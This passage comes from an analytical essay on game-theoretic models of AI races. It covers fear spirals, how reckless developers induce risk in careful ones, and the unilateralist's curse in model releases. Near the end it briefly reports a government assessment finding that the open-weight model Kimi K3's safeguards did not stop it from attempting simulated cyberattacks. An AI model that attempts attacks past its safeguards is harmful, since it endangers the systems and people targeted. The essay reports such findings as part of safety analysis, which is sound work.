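The result depends heavily on the upper limit of the range, though. If all values of α in the range are equally common, the result holds only for upper limits up to 1. Schaefer and Sohn don't discuss what happens if α runs from 0.283 to 2 instead, but it can be calculated from their formula. About 3 percent of players are unconditional defectors, so at most 97.1 percent can hold back. This falls to 95.9 and then 95.3 percent in the next rounds, and settles at about 95 percent. The defectors have led only about another 2 percent of the population to defect, whereas with an upper limit of 1, the same 3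 percent would have ended all restraint.

This second population is unusually fond of equality. A player with α = 2 would value taking $3 from a peaceful partner at −3, and many real people would surely mind less than that. Schaefer and Sohn describe their requirement roughly as a population that is "not too altruistic", and they acknowledge that some distributions leave an equilibrium in which part of the population cooperates. So the model shows that a tiny minority can destroy trust, but whether it would do so in a given population depends on everyone else's preferences, which have to be measured.

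Even in the more modest population, if members expect fewer than about 72 percent of others to hold back, the share who do so falls to zero under the same formula instead of rising to 95 percent. A scare that made people temporarily suspicious could cause this without changing anyone's α.

### What stops the spread

Doves stop the chain in Baliga and Sjöström's game because no amount of fear makes them strike. Schaefer and Sohn's model has no doves, since everyone would rather strike than hold back against a partner who is certain to strike. In that model, only players who will hold back even if a fair number of others strike can stop the chain.

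A gap between types can also stop fear from spreading. *Arms Races and Negotiations* gives the exact condition for total unravelling in a game with the same payoffs, no doves and a few dominators. If, for every possible cost c, the share of players with lower costs is at least c/d, everybody strikes, however rare the dominators are. If the condition fails for even one value of c, and μ is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which some players hold back.

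Suppose 2 percent of players are dominators and all the others have costs between 0.4 and 0.6, with μ = 0.1 and d = 1 as before. The most nervous moderate, with a cost of 0.4, tolerates a one in three chance of attack but faces only a 2 percent chance. No moderate strikes, so there is no second round, even though the population contains no doves. Fear spreads only if there are players who are just slightly more trusting than the last ones to strike. Baliga and Sjöström say there was no contagion for the same reason in an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which had greedy states and security-seeking states and nothing in between.

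The trap therefore depends partly on uncertainty about the players, and *Arms Races and Negotiations* includes a case in which knowing one side's type is enough to prevent it. In the last row of the table, costs run up to 0.95 and everybody strikes. But if everyone can see one player's cost and it is at least 0.195, as about 80 percent of costs are, there is an equilibrium in which this player holds back and only a dominator would attack it. The known player accepts a 10.5 percent risk of attack. A moderate rival has nothing to fear from it and holds back too.

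An AI company with a reputation for caution might therefore calm a rival whose own intentions are unclear. The rival would have to believe that reputation, and the company would bear the risk that the rival was reckless.

The trap can apply to AI even though there are only a handful of leading developers. The smooth range of types in these models is the range of attitudes a player thinks its rival might have. A single rival is therefore enough to start the reasoning, if a company can't rule out any attitude to risk from the most reckless to fairly cautious. Knowing its rivals well would help a company more than having few of them.

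### Whether anyone has to want to dominate

Philosophers disagree about how much of this depends on dominators. *Why We Can’t All Just Get Along* (2002) treats them as central, and argues that Hobbes's state of nature is an assurance dilemma because he describes both dominators and moderates. Moehler leaves dominators out. Schaefer and Sohn say that Moehler places foolish and aggressive people only in an "extended state of nature", whereas Hobbes puts aggressive people in the state of nature itself. They also point out that an assurance game can end in peace, so it can't show that war is inevitable.

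Chung's model makes war the only outcome, but it requires either a substantial share of dominators or players who value their lives extremely highly. In Peter Vanderschraaf's simulations, in *War or peace?* (2006), a tiny share of dominators is enough to cause war. According to Schaefer and Sohn's account, there is no war without dominators except in special cases, such as when moderates often attack by accident.

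Schaefer and Sohn believe they have removed the need for dominators. In their example, every unconditional defector has an α between 0.2 and 1/3. These players, whom they call marginally modest, dislike being ahead, but not enough to turn down an extra dollar.

An obvious objection is that barely modest defectors play the same role as dominators in the older models, because they attack peaceful partners and their existence frightens everyone else. Schaefer and Sohn raise this objection themselves and mostly concede it, since their model also needs dominators if the term covers anyone who would strike a restrained partner. But they maintain that the older models couldn't distinguish greed from a love of domination. They add that in their own model, trust can collapse before players meet a defector, because the whole chain takes place in the players' reasoning.

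In these models, peace remains possible unless moderates believe that someone might strike a peaceful rival. That person's motive seems to make no difference to the moderates' fear, but it does affect the remedy. A smaller reward for striking can deter the greedy, but not those who enjoy being ahead. If the reward fell from $3 to $2.50, Schaefer and Sohn's example would have no unconditional defectors left, and everyone could hold back.

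Fear that the other player is a dominator can lead moderates to attack, even when neither player is one. In the invented example of a first strike, 3.4 percent of players are dominators and everybody attacks, so about 93 percent of the wars are between two moderates. Baliga and Sjöström quote Hobbes, who argued that even if the wicked are fewer than the righteous, "because we cannot distinguish them, there is a necessity of suspecting".

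The outbreak of a conflict is therefore poor evidence that somebody wanted it. The First World War is the standard example. Germany's plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. So when Russia mobilised, Germany attacked France, despite Russian assurances that the mobilisation was not aimed at Germany. On this reading, each power struck because it was afraid to wait. But the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany was seeking territory and commercial power, which would make it a dominator. Baliga and Sjöström take the long debate that followed as a sign that true motives are hard to discern. A future historian of an AI race could face the same difficulty, since fear and ambition would both make developers rush.

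### How far ahead players think

For restraint to unravel through reasoning alone, each player must foresee that the unconditional defectors will strike, that the most nervous moderates will foresee this and strike too, that slightly calmer moderates will foresee that in turn, and so on. Schaefer and Sohn call the assumption behind this reasoning common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all players are rational, all know it, all know that the others know it, and so on without limit.

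Their example needs only three steps of reasoning, which doesn't seem too much to expect from a government or a large company. Smaller minorities need longer chains. If α runs from 0.323 to 1, about 1.5 percent of players are unconditional defectors, and trust takes ten steps to disappear. If everyone stopped thinking after three steps, 95 percent would still hold back. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, with μ = 0.01, d = 1 and costs up to 0.95, dominators are about 1 percent of players. After five steps, 6 percent of players strike, and it takes about 40 steps before everyone does. The claim that a vanishingly small minority is enough therefore relies on long chains of reasoning, which real people are least likely to follow.

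But limited reasoning doesn't guarantee peace. These chains start from the hopeful assumption that everyone who might hold back will. A player who starts out suspicious can skip most of the steps. In Schaefer and Sohn's model, anyone, however modest, will strike at once if they expect fewer than half of the others to hold back.

Players can also learn from experience what they failed to work out in advance. Vanderschraaf considers common rationality unrealistic in anarchy, and instead has players adjust to what has worked before. Schaefer and Sohn answer that such simple learning may be just as unrealistic. AI developers probably fall somewhere in between, since they can reason about their rivals and also watch what those rivals release.

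If developers reacted in each round to how many others had held back in the round before, they would go through the same steps in real time. In the ten-step case, the decline would be easy to miss at first. The share holding back would still be 91 percent after five rounds and 82 percent after seven, but would then fall to 71 percent, 29 percent, and finally zero. There would be time to intervene, but most of it would pass while restraint still looked stable.

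## Whether a reckless rival makes a cautious developer speed up

The fear spiral depends on players answering aggression with aggression, and AI developers may not do so. If careful developers slowed down when a reckless one sped up, a few reckless developers would have a disproportionately small effect.

Each of Hobbes's players gains T − R by striking a rival that holds back and P − S by striking one that strikes, though either gain may be negative. The players' actions are strategic complements if P − S is larger. They are strategic substitutes if T − R is larger, because the rival's aggression then makes striking less attractive.

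A moderate loses by striking a peaceful rival and gains by striking a hostile one, so for moderates the actions are always complements, meaning that a rival's hostility makes striking more attractive. A careful developer that doesn't speed up in response to a reckless one must therefore rank the four outcomes differently from a moderate.

### When aggression deters

*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) gives the example of two countries that claim the same territory. If only one sends soldiers, it takes the territory easily. If both do, a war may break out, and the territory may not be worth a war. Each country would therefore send soldiers only if it expected the other not to. This is a game of chicken, and the paper calls such players opportunists. An opportunist is a dominator, since it would rather prevail than share, but it isn't an unconditional defector,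 because it backs down when it expects resistance.

The game used earlier for the fear spiral becomes a game of this kind if two of its numbers are swapped. In the first example, with private costs of up to 1.5, the gain from striking a peaceful rival was 0.1 and the loss from holding back against a hostile one was 1. Fear raised the share who struck from 6.7 to 16.7 percent. Suppose instead that the gain is 1 and the loss is 0.1. Now 66.7 percent of players would strike a rival they knew to be peaceful. But the rival may also strike, in which case striking only avoids the loss of 0.1, so only 41.7 percent end up striking. Uncertainty here promotes peace, in the words of Baliga and Sjöström, "by keeping greed in check".

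The two versions also give different results when a few unconditional defectors join the population. Suppose these newcomers raise the share who strike by 1 percentage point before anyone reacts. In the fear spiral, others then strike too, and the increase grows to about 2.5 points. In the second version, some opportunists back down, and the increase shrinks to about 0.6 points.

Economists found the first half of this pattern in other settings. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) studied economies in which some people form expectations well and others badly, and found that the naive people have a disproportionate effect if actions are complements. *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (Camerer and Fehr, 2006) similarly argued that a selfish minority can cause cooperation to fail if its behaviour gives the unselfish majority a reason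 to copy it. An unselfish minority can also bring about cooperation. Complements therefore magnify the effect of whichever minority moves first, including a careful one.

A drawback of substitutes is that the most aggressive player gets its way. Baliga and Sjöström compare two players when everyone knows that one is likely to be more hostile. If actions are substitutes, the less hostile player is intimidated, which emboldens the more hostile one. If careful AI developers behaved like this, there would be less recklessness in total, but the most advanced systems would tend to come from the most reckless developer. If actions are complements, the player with the more peaceful reputation is quicker to attack because it feels more threatened.

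In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström model a conflict between two sides and an extremist who can only send public messages. A hawkish extremist can provoke both sides into aggression if their actions are complements, but has no influence if they are substitutes. On this account, public calls to win the AI race at any cost would be dangerous only where developers already fear each other.

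*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) finds that actions are substitutes, meaning that one player's aggression makes the other back down, if conflict is very costly or the advantage of moving first is small. The cost of an AI disaster is a weaker reason to back down than the cost of conflict in this model. A player in the model who gives way avoids the conflict, but a developer that gives way to a reckless rival is still exposed to the rival's accidents.

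### The early race model

Most formal work on AI races studies how much safety each developer gives up for speed, rather than whether it strikes. Later authors most often start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As Emery, Park and Trager (2022) describe it in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, each team has a skill level x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its performance is x − s, so safety slows it down. The team with the best performance wins and builds the technology, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

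The teams also have a level of enmity, e, between 0 and 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes enmity as how a team compares a rival's victory with a disaster. A team with no enmity is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

A case with two teams that know each other's skill shows how the follower affects the leader. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The leader is ahead in skill by Δ (delta) and chooses a safety level s.

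- If the follower lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s.
- If it wins by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, it expects almost s − Δ.

The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e). If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.25, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If enmity is 1 with the same lead, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

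Armstrong and his co-authors assign every team the same level of enmity, but the e in this calculation is the follower's. Even a leader with no enmity would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead of a follower with an enmity of 1. It would also want to stay ahead, because it can always win with a safety level 0.2 higher than the follower's, which is safer than letting the follower win. In this example, the hostile follower never builds anything, but it quadruples the chance of disaster by leading the leader to cut safety.

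### What changes when the outcome is less certain

In that model, the slightest advantage in performance guarantees victory. Emery and colleagues consider this extreme because progress in AI depends partly on luck, so they treat victory as a matter of chance. Decisiveness is their measure of how much a small lead improves the odds. In most of the cases they examine, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, because cutting safety raises the chance of victory more. A careful developer therefore has less reason to cut safety in response to a reckless rival if a few months' lead is unlikely to settle the race.

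Decisiveness also determines whether it is good for developers to know each other's skill. Armstrong and his co-authors found that this knowledge makes a race between bitter rivals more dangerous, but Emery and colleagues find that this holds only in highly decisive races. Developers who learn that they are nearly equal may race harder, while those who learn that they are far apart compete less. In less decisive races the second effect is larger, so it is usually safer for developers to know each other's skill.

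Baliga and Sjöström analyze a related case involving arms inspections. A major power has to decide whether to attack a small country that may have weapons of mass destruction. A fearful power would attack if it knew that the country was armed, and a greedy one would attack if it knew that the country was not. If the country can't tell which kind of power it faces, secrecy may protect it from both. An AI company deciding whether to reveal a breakthrough has a similar problem if the news would spur on one rival and discourage another.

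Emery and colleagues also change the model so that the losers of the race, not just the winner, can cause disasters. The more the overall risk depends on the losers' safety, the more dangerous the race becomes. One reason is that the losers tend to be the less skilled developers, who cut more corners. The other is moral hazard, in which each developer relies on the others' precautions and takes fewer of its own.

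### More firms and one cautious entrant

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes "doom" less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

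In the model, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win. This would explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn about a technology while hurrying to build it.

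Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the same critical number of firms. With few firms, giving each more resources can make the outcome safer, because firms can put resources into safety as well as speed. Limiting every firm's computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Mergers, which reduce the number of firms, can help in some circumstances.

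In this model, if a firm can credibly commit to going slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. A public project that puts safety first can have the same effect on private companies. Speed is therefore a strategic complement, meaning that a firm has more reason to go fast when its rivals do. A newcomer known to care only about speed should then make the existing firms hurry.

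That last step is an inference, because few models of AI races include developers with different attitudes to risk. Armstrong and his co-authors, like Emery and colleagues, let developers differ in skill but not in enmity. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues vary the number of firms and how much each can spend, and their closest example of a developer with a different attitude is the cautious public project. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* have the same profits and the same view of the danger. *Racing to Ruin* is an exception, because it includes a "crazy type" that never stops. Most of these models therefore show how similar developers can race each other into danger. Applying them to a reckless rival means assuming that the rival will race anyway and asking how a careful developer would respond.

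### Whether a shared disaster removes the reason to race

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simple model of two sides that each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing happens. The first side to build it wins and takes something from the other, so its gain equals the other's loss. If both build it, each is equally likely to win. With some probability, the winner loses control of its system, which is a disaster for both sides.

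The table shows one side's average payoffs when victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and disaster −9. The last row covers a case, discussed below, in which the loser's system can also cause a disaster.

| What happens | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds (T) | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Only the rival builds (S) | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Both build, and only the winner's system is dangerous (P) | −0.45 | −1.80 |
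| Both build, and each system is dangerous (P) | −0.88 | −3.24 |

If only the winner's system is dangerous and the risk of disaster is 5 percent, each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the post's title. If the risk is 20 percent, building alone is worse than mutual restraint, and both sides become moderates. The change happens at 10 percent because disaster is assumed to be nine times as bad as victory is good. In general, restraint becomes possible once the risk exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of victory and D is the harm from disaster. This threshold would be as high as 50 percent only if disaster were no worse than victory was good.

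A commenter on the post objected that superintelligence might let individual leaders escape death from old age. A leader who hoped for that would have a reason not to wait, and might build it despite risks that would deter someone else.

By this argument, two sides that both fear disaster could agree to hold back, but it doesn't follow that a careful side would keep holding back if its rival were reckless. At a 20 percent risk of disaster, a side that expects its rival to build gets a payoff of −1.8 by joining in and −2.6 by staying out. Disaster is equally likely either way, so the careful side can only change who wins if there is no disaster.

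Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches the same result with tools from finance. Firms facing great uncertainty usually benefit from delaying an investment, because they can avoid the mistakes of those that go first. But if the first mover's mistake ruins everybody, the loss is the same whether a firm goes first or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. In Tan's model, two states deploy AGI early although each expects to lose by it. Smaller accidents don't stop them, because the winner still takes everything. They would wait if second place were worth something, or if the state that caused a disaster bore enough of the harm itself.

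The cancellation holds only if the rival will deploy anyway and joining in adds no danger. The first condition is a fair assumption about a reckless developer. The second is open to doubt, because two hurried projects may well be more dangerous than one.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses this possibility in its comments, and the last row of the table shows its effect when the two systems fail independently. At a risk of 20 percent, joining a reckless rival now yields −3.24 and staying out still yields −2.6, so the careful side stays out. With these payoffs, it stays out whenever each system's risk is above about 11 percent (one in nine), and below 10 percent it builds whatever the rival does. Its decision depends on what it expects the rival to do only when the risk is between 10 and 11 percent, so a reckless rival would almost never change its behaviour.

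This is the best case for thinking that a shared catastrophe removes the reason to match a reckless developer, but it depends on how much danger the second project adds. If the loser's system adds half as much danger, perhaps because the winner can usually contain it, the careful side matches a reckless rival at any risk from 10 to 22 percent. If it adds a ninth as much or less, the careful side always matches.

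In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. If the leader slows to the pace of that research, it avoids the danger but gives up some growth in profit. Fudenberg and Koh find that the leader's best reply to a rival that always races depends on whether the danger exceeds (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed and α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits.

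In one of their examples, this limit is 1 and the danger, expressed as an equivalent constant rate of disaster, is 0.9. The leader does slightly better by racing at once, which is worth 0.3448 to it, than by slowing down until the rival catches up, which is worth 0.3396. If the danger were above 1, the leader would gain by slowing down for a while, even though its rival would never slow down in return.

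But the leader can only do this while it is ahead. Once the rival has caught up and keeps racing, the rival's progress determines the danger, so the careful firm's restraint no longer protects anyone. In this model, a reckless developer influences the others most when it is level with them or ahead.

In some other models, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk of a setback falls only on the developer that behaves unsafely.

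### A developer that thinks itself safer

So far we have assumed that the careful developer's system is as dangerous as its rival's. If the careful developer believes its own system is safer, it has another reason to race, to keep the reckless rival from winning. Tan calls this the "Savior's Trap".

Suppose the developer puts the risk of disaster from its own system at 5 percent and from its rival's at 20 percent. Staying out is still worth −2.6. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, joining the race is worth −1.05, compared with −1.8 for a developer that thinks it is no safer than its rival. So the more reckless the rival seems, the stronger the reason to race. A developer that didn't care who won would race too, since joining reduces the chance of disaster from 20 to 12.5 percent.

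This belief can also defeat the strongest argument for staying out, which is that each system can cause a disaster. A developer that puts the risk from each system at 20 percent stays out. One that puts its own at 5 percent and its rival's at 20 expects −2.16 from joining and −2.6 from staying out, so it joins. It can't claim to be protecting anybody, because a second system raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 24 percent. It joins because it would rather win and considers its own contribution to the danger small enough to accept.

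Two developers can each believe they are the safer one, although at most one is right. Tan warns that when everybody reasons this way, the total risk rises.

### Direct and induced risk

A reckless developer can make a disaster more likely in two ways. Its direct risk is the extra chance that it will cause a disaster itself. Its induced risk is the extra danger that other developers create in response to it.

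Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent. Then one developer becomes reckless, and its chance rises to 5 percent.

| How the other four reply | Each one's risk | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| They become more careful | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| They change nothing | 1% | 8.7% |
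| They cut some safety | 3% | 15.9% |

If the other four developers don't react to the reckless one, the chance of a disaster rises by 3.8 percentage points, which is the direct risk. If they go halfway towards matching it, the chance rises by another 7.2 points. This induced risk is almost twice the direct risk, even though all four are still more careful than the reckless developer. If they become more careful instead, they cancel about half of the direct risk.

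As a rough rule, the ratio of induced to direct risk is the number of other developers multiplied by the share of the reckless developer's extra risk that each of them copies. If four others each copy a quarter of that extra risk, the total added risk doubles. Small responses from many developers can therefore add as much risk as a large response from one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that people respond to rivals in this way, with players influenced by their opponent's last move and by falling behind.

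The example leaves out another kind of induced risk. *Against racing to AGI* argues that faster progress leaves less time to study AI systems at each level of ability before stronger ones arrive. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety research. A developer that kept all its precautions would still be less safe if the research they depend on had fallen behind.

Closing down a reckless developer removes the direct risk it poses at once, but the others will return to their old pace only if they feel safe from each other. Emery and colleagues give the Manhattan Project as an example of how long a reaction to a rival can last. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.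 Emery and colleagues add, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become clear.

Induced risk can arise even between two careful developers, like the wars between moderates described earlier. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from whichever firm is ahead, so a sensible firm adds no harm by racing alongside one that never stops. Suppose that 20 percent of firms never stop and trust is low enough for every firm to race. In 36 percent of pairs, at least one firm would have raced to disaster anyway. In the other 64 percent, both firms are sensible and race only out of fear, so fear causes most of the disasters in Fudenberg and Koh's model under these numbers.

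If only the winner's system matters, a careful developer that speeds up can reduce the total risk, because its own system becomes more dangerous but the reckless developer becomes less likely to win. Suppose the reckless developer has a 40 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster if it does, while the careful developer would have a 10 percent chance of causing one if it won. The total risk is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 percent. If speeding up doubles the careful developer's own risk to 20 percent but cuts its rival's chance of winning to 10 percent, the total falls to 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 23 percent.

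Speeding up would be the safer choice here, but with little room for error, because the careful developer's risk after speeding up has to stay below about 23 percent. If the developer estimates that risk at 20 percent and it is actually 30, the total risk of disaster rises to 32 percent, which is higher than if the developer had not sped up to prevent one.

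## When the most optimistic developer decides for everyone

A developer that misjudges a danger can harm everyone even if its rivals don't react to it. Suppose several developers could each publish a dangerous AI system, and one publication is enough to do the damage. The outcome then depends on whichever developer most underestimates the danger, however careful the others are.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, it arises even though everyone cares only about the common good. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they became the country's most hated pest.

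### How honest errors add up

In the model, releasing a system has some true value for the world, which may be negative. Each developer estimates this value with a random error and releases the system if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

Suppose the true value is −1, so release would be a mistake, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the system only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which has a probability of 16 percent. The chance that at least one of five developers releases it is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 percent. With ten developers it is 82 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent. Each additional developer raises this risk, even if it is as careful as the rest. The group leans towards optimism even though no single developer does, because the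 highest estimate decides whether the system is released.

The opposite mistake is much rarer. If the true value were +1, the system would stay unreleased only if all five developers badly underestimated it, which would happen about once in 10,000 cases.

A developer that releases the harmful system sincerely believes that doing so will benefit the world. By a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), it overestimates the value of release by about 1.53 points on average, so it typically believes that release is worth about half a point to the world. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

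### When developers make the same mistakes

AI companies share staff and research, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Correlation measures how closely the errors go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table keeps the true value at −1 and gives two results for five developers.

| Correlation between errors | At least one estimate is above zero | The average estimate is above zero |
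|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 9.8% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 14% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

The chance of a harmful release falls as the correlation rises, because the developers differ less from one another. At a correlation of 1, all five behave like a single developer.

But shared errors also make the average less reliable. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the variance of an average of k estimates as [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] times the variance of one estimate, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. However many estimates go into the average, its variance never falls below ρ times the variance of one estimate. Twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. If five AI companies with similar staff and similar tests all think a system is safe, their agreement may be little more reassuring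 than one company's opinion.

### Three remedies and a developer that refuses them

Bostrom and colleagues want people in this position to become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to do it.

The most direct remedy is for developers to pool their data and reasoning. If the five developers act on the average of their independent estimates, the chance of a harmful release falls from 58 percent to 1.3 percent.

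Developers that still disagree can defer to the group, for instance by majority vote. Each keeps its own opinion but accepts the result. The group would then err only if at least three of the five made the same mistake, which has a probability of 3.1 percent.

A developer that can't consult the others can discount its own optimism. Its decision matters only if everyone else holds back, so it should estimate the value of release as if it were the most optimistic developer. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before a developer acts on it, assuming that true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each developer's threshold is 0.54 when there are two developers and 1 when there are four.

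*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that fully rational agents would discount in this way without any special principle. If all the others hold back, they have probably noticed something that the optimist missed. But if everyone always held back for this reason, nobody could infer their opinions from their restraint, and it would make sense to trust one's own judgement again. Agents should therefore act on a favourable impression only some of the time. With 15 agents whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time, and who consider wrongly acting and wrongly holding back equally bad, each should act on a favourable impression about 15 percent of the time. If the action is harmful, somebody would still take it 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if they all trusted their impressions. A majority vote would reduce this to less than 2 percent.

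All three remedies depend on developers complying voluntarily. The next table shows what happens in the earlier case of five developers with independent errors if one of them ignores the remedy and acts on its own estimate. The discounting results use a threshold of 1.

| Remedy | All five comply | One ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling estimates | 1.3% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 17% |
| Discounting | 11% | 23% |

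The remedies still help a great deal, since the chance of a harmful release without them is 58 percent. But they can't lower that chance below 16 percent, the holdout's own chance of making the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which four nations agree to vote on a project to cool the planet and a fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the others might exclude the fifth nation from the vote, which seems fair but wouldn't prevent it from going ahead.

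A developer may refuse to hold back a model because it looks at the same evidence as the others and still thinks release is good. The dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a current example. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by many technology companies, concedes that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it releases them. It still argues that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, because more people can find and fix a model's flaws. Anthropic replied that the opposite is at least as likely. It fears that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

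People with access to private information can also disagree. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some insiders think the problem of controlling the most advanced models is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

A vote on open weights would not favour caution either. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the letter's signatories and calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. A company can support open weights in general without supporting the release of a particular dangerous model, but the example shows that a majority can be on the optimistic side. One reason to expect this, according to Bostrom and colleagues, is that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the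 ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. In AI, it would leave out everyone who decided against building advanced systems because of the danger.

A developer may also refuse because it thinks it is safer than its rivals. Tan connects this "Savior's Trap" to the curse, although the basic model assumes that release has the same value whoever does it. A developer unusually sure of its own safety has reason to suspect it is wrong, but this will influence the developer only if it accepts the argument for discounting.

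### Partial release, late responses and vetoes

AI developers have more options than the model's two, release and no release. A company can keep a system for internal use, offer it to selected customers or sell access without releasing the weights. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets vetted organisations use its cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws, according to The Next Web. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness, which a developer would choose between based on how safe its system has proved to be.

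Releasing a system in stages gives a developer a chance to notice its mistake. Suppose each developer starts with a limited release and then makes a new estimate with an independent error. A developer would have to make the same mistake twice to go on to full release, which has a probability of 2.5 percent. The chance that at least one of five developers does so falls from 58 percent to 12 percent. This assumes that the limited release is harmless and that the second estimate doesn't repeat the errors of the first. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Staged release also only helps if developers follow the stages, and the most optimistic developer is the most likely to skip one.

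A mistaken release does less harm if others can respond to it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists among AI researcher Yann LeCun's premises that countermeasures will follow each breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if the leading companies had their own systems under control, their lead of about six months would limit the threat from open models. The British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of only four to five months on some cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

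The Chinese model Kimi K3 shows how this can work. Its developer, Moonshot AI, launched it 11 days before a self-imposed deadline for publishing the weights, and has since published them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined the model, and according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But it never managed to run code of its choice in 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the most capable comparison models did so in 20 on average. Defenders with access to stronger models should therefore have an advantage over attackers who rely on Kimi K3. However, a lead of a few months would help them much less against a biological virus, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

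In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that institutions already deal with many cases of the curse. For example, a researcher can put forward a promising drug molecule despite possible side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

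If any one party can block an action, the curse works in reverse, and the most pessimistic party decides. Suppose the true value of release is +1 and each of five developers has a veto. The chance that at least one wrongly blocks the release is again 58 percent. Giving every developer a veto would therefore replace the risk of harmful releases with the risk of blocking beneficial ones. A majority vote would be wrong only 3.1 percent of the time in either case.

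The developer that sees the least danger can also block an agreement to hold back if the agreement takes effect only when every developer signs. Requiring fewer signatures would remove this veto but leave the non-signers free to release their systems. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, add that better coordination can be harmful if it strengthens a group that is already too powerful, such as a cartel of crime bosses. Competitors of the leading AI companies might raise the same objection to an agreement among those companies.

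*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, have often done great good, and that pressure to conform is already strong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have made history worse, but reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember. The post also argues that people already understand the harms well in areas that need special caution, such as weapons technology. This is hard to claim for advanced AI, because the companies building it disagree about whether publishing a model makes the world safer.

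### Mistakes and motives

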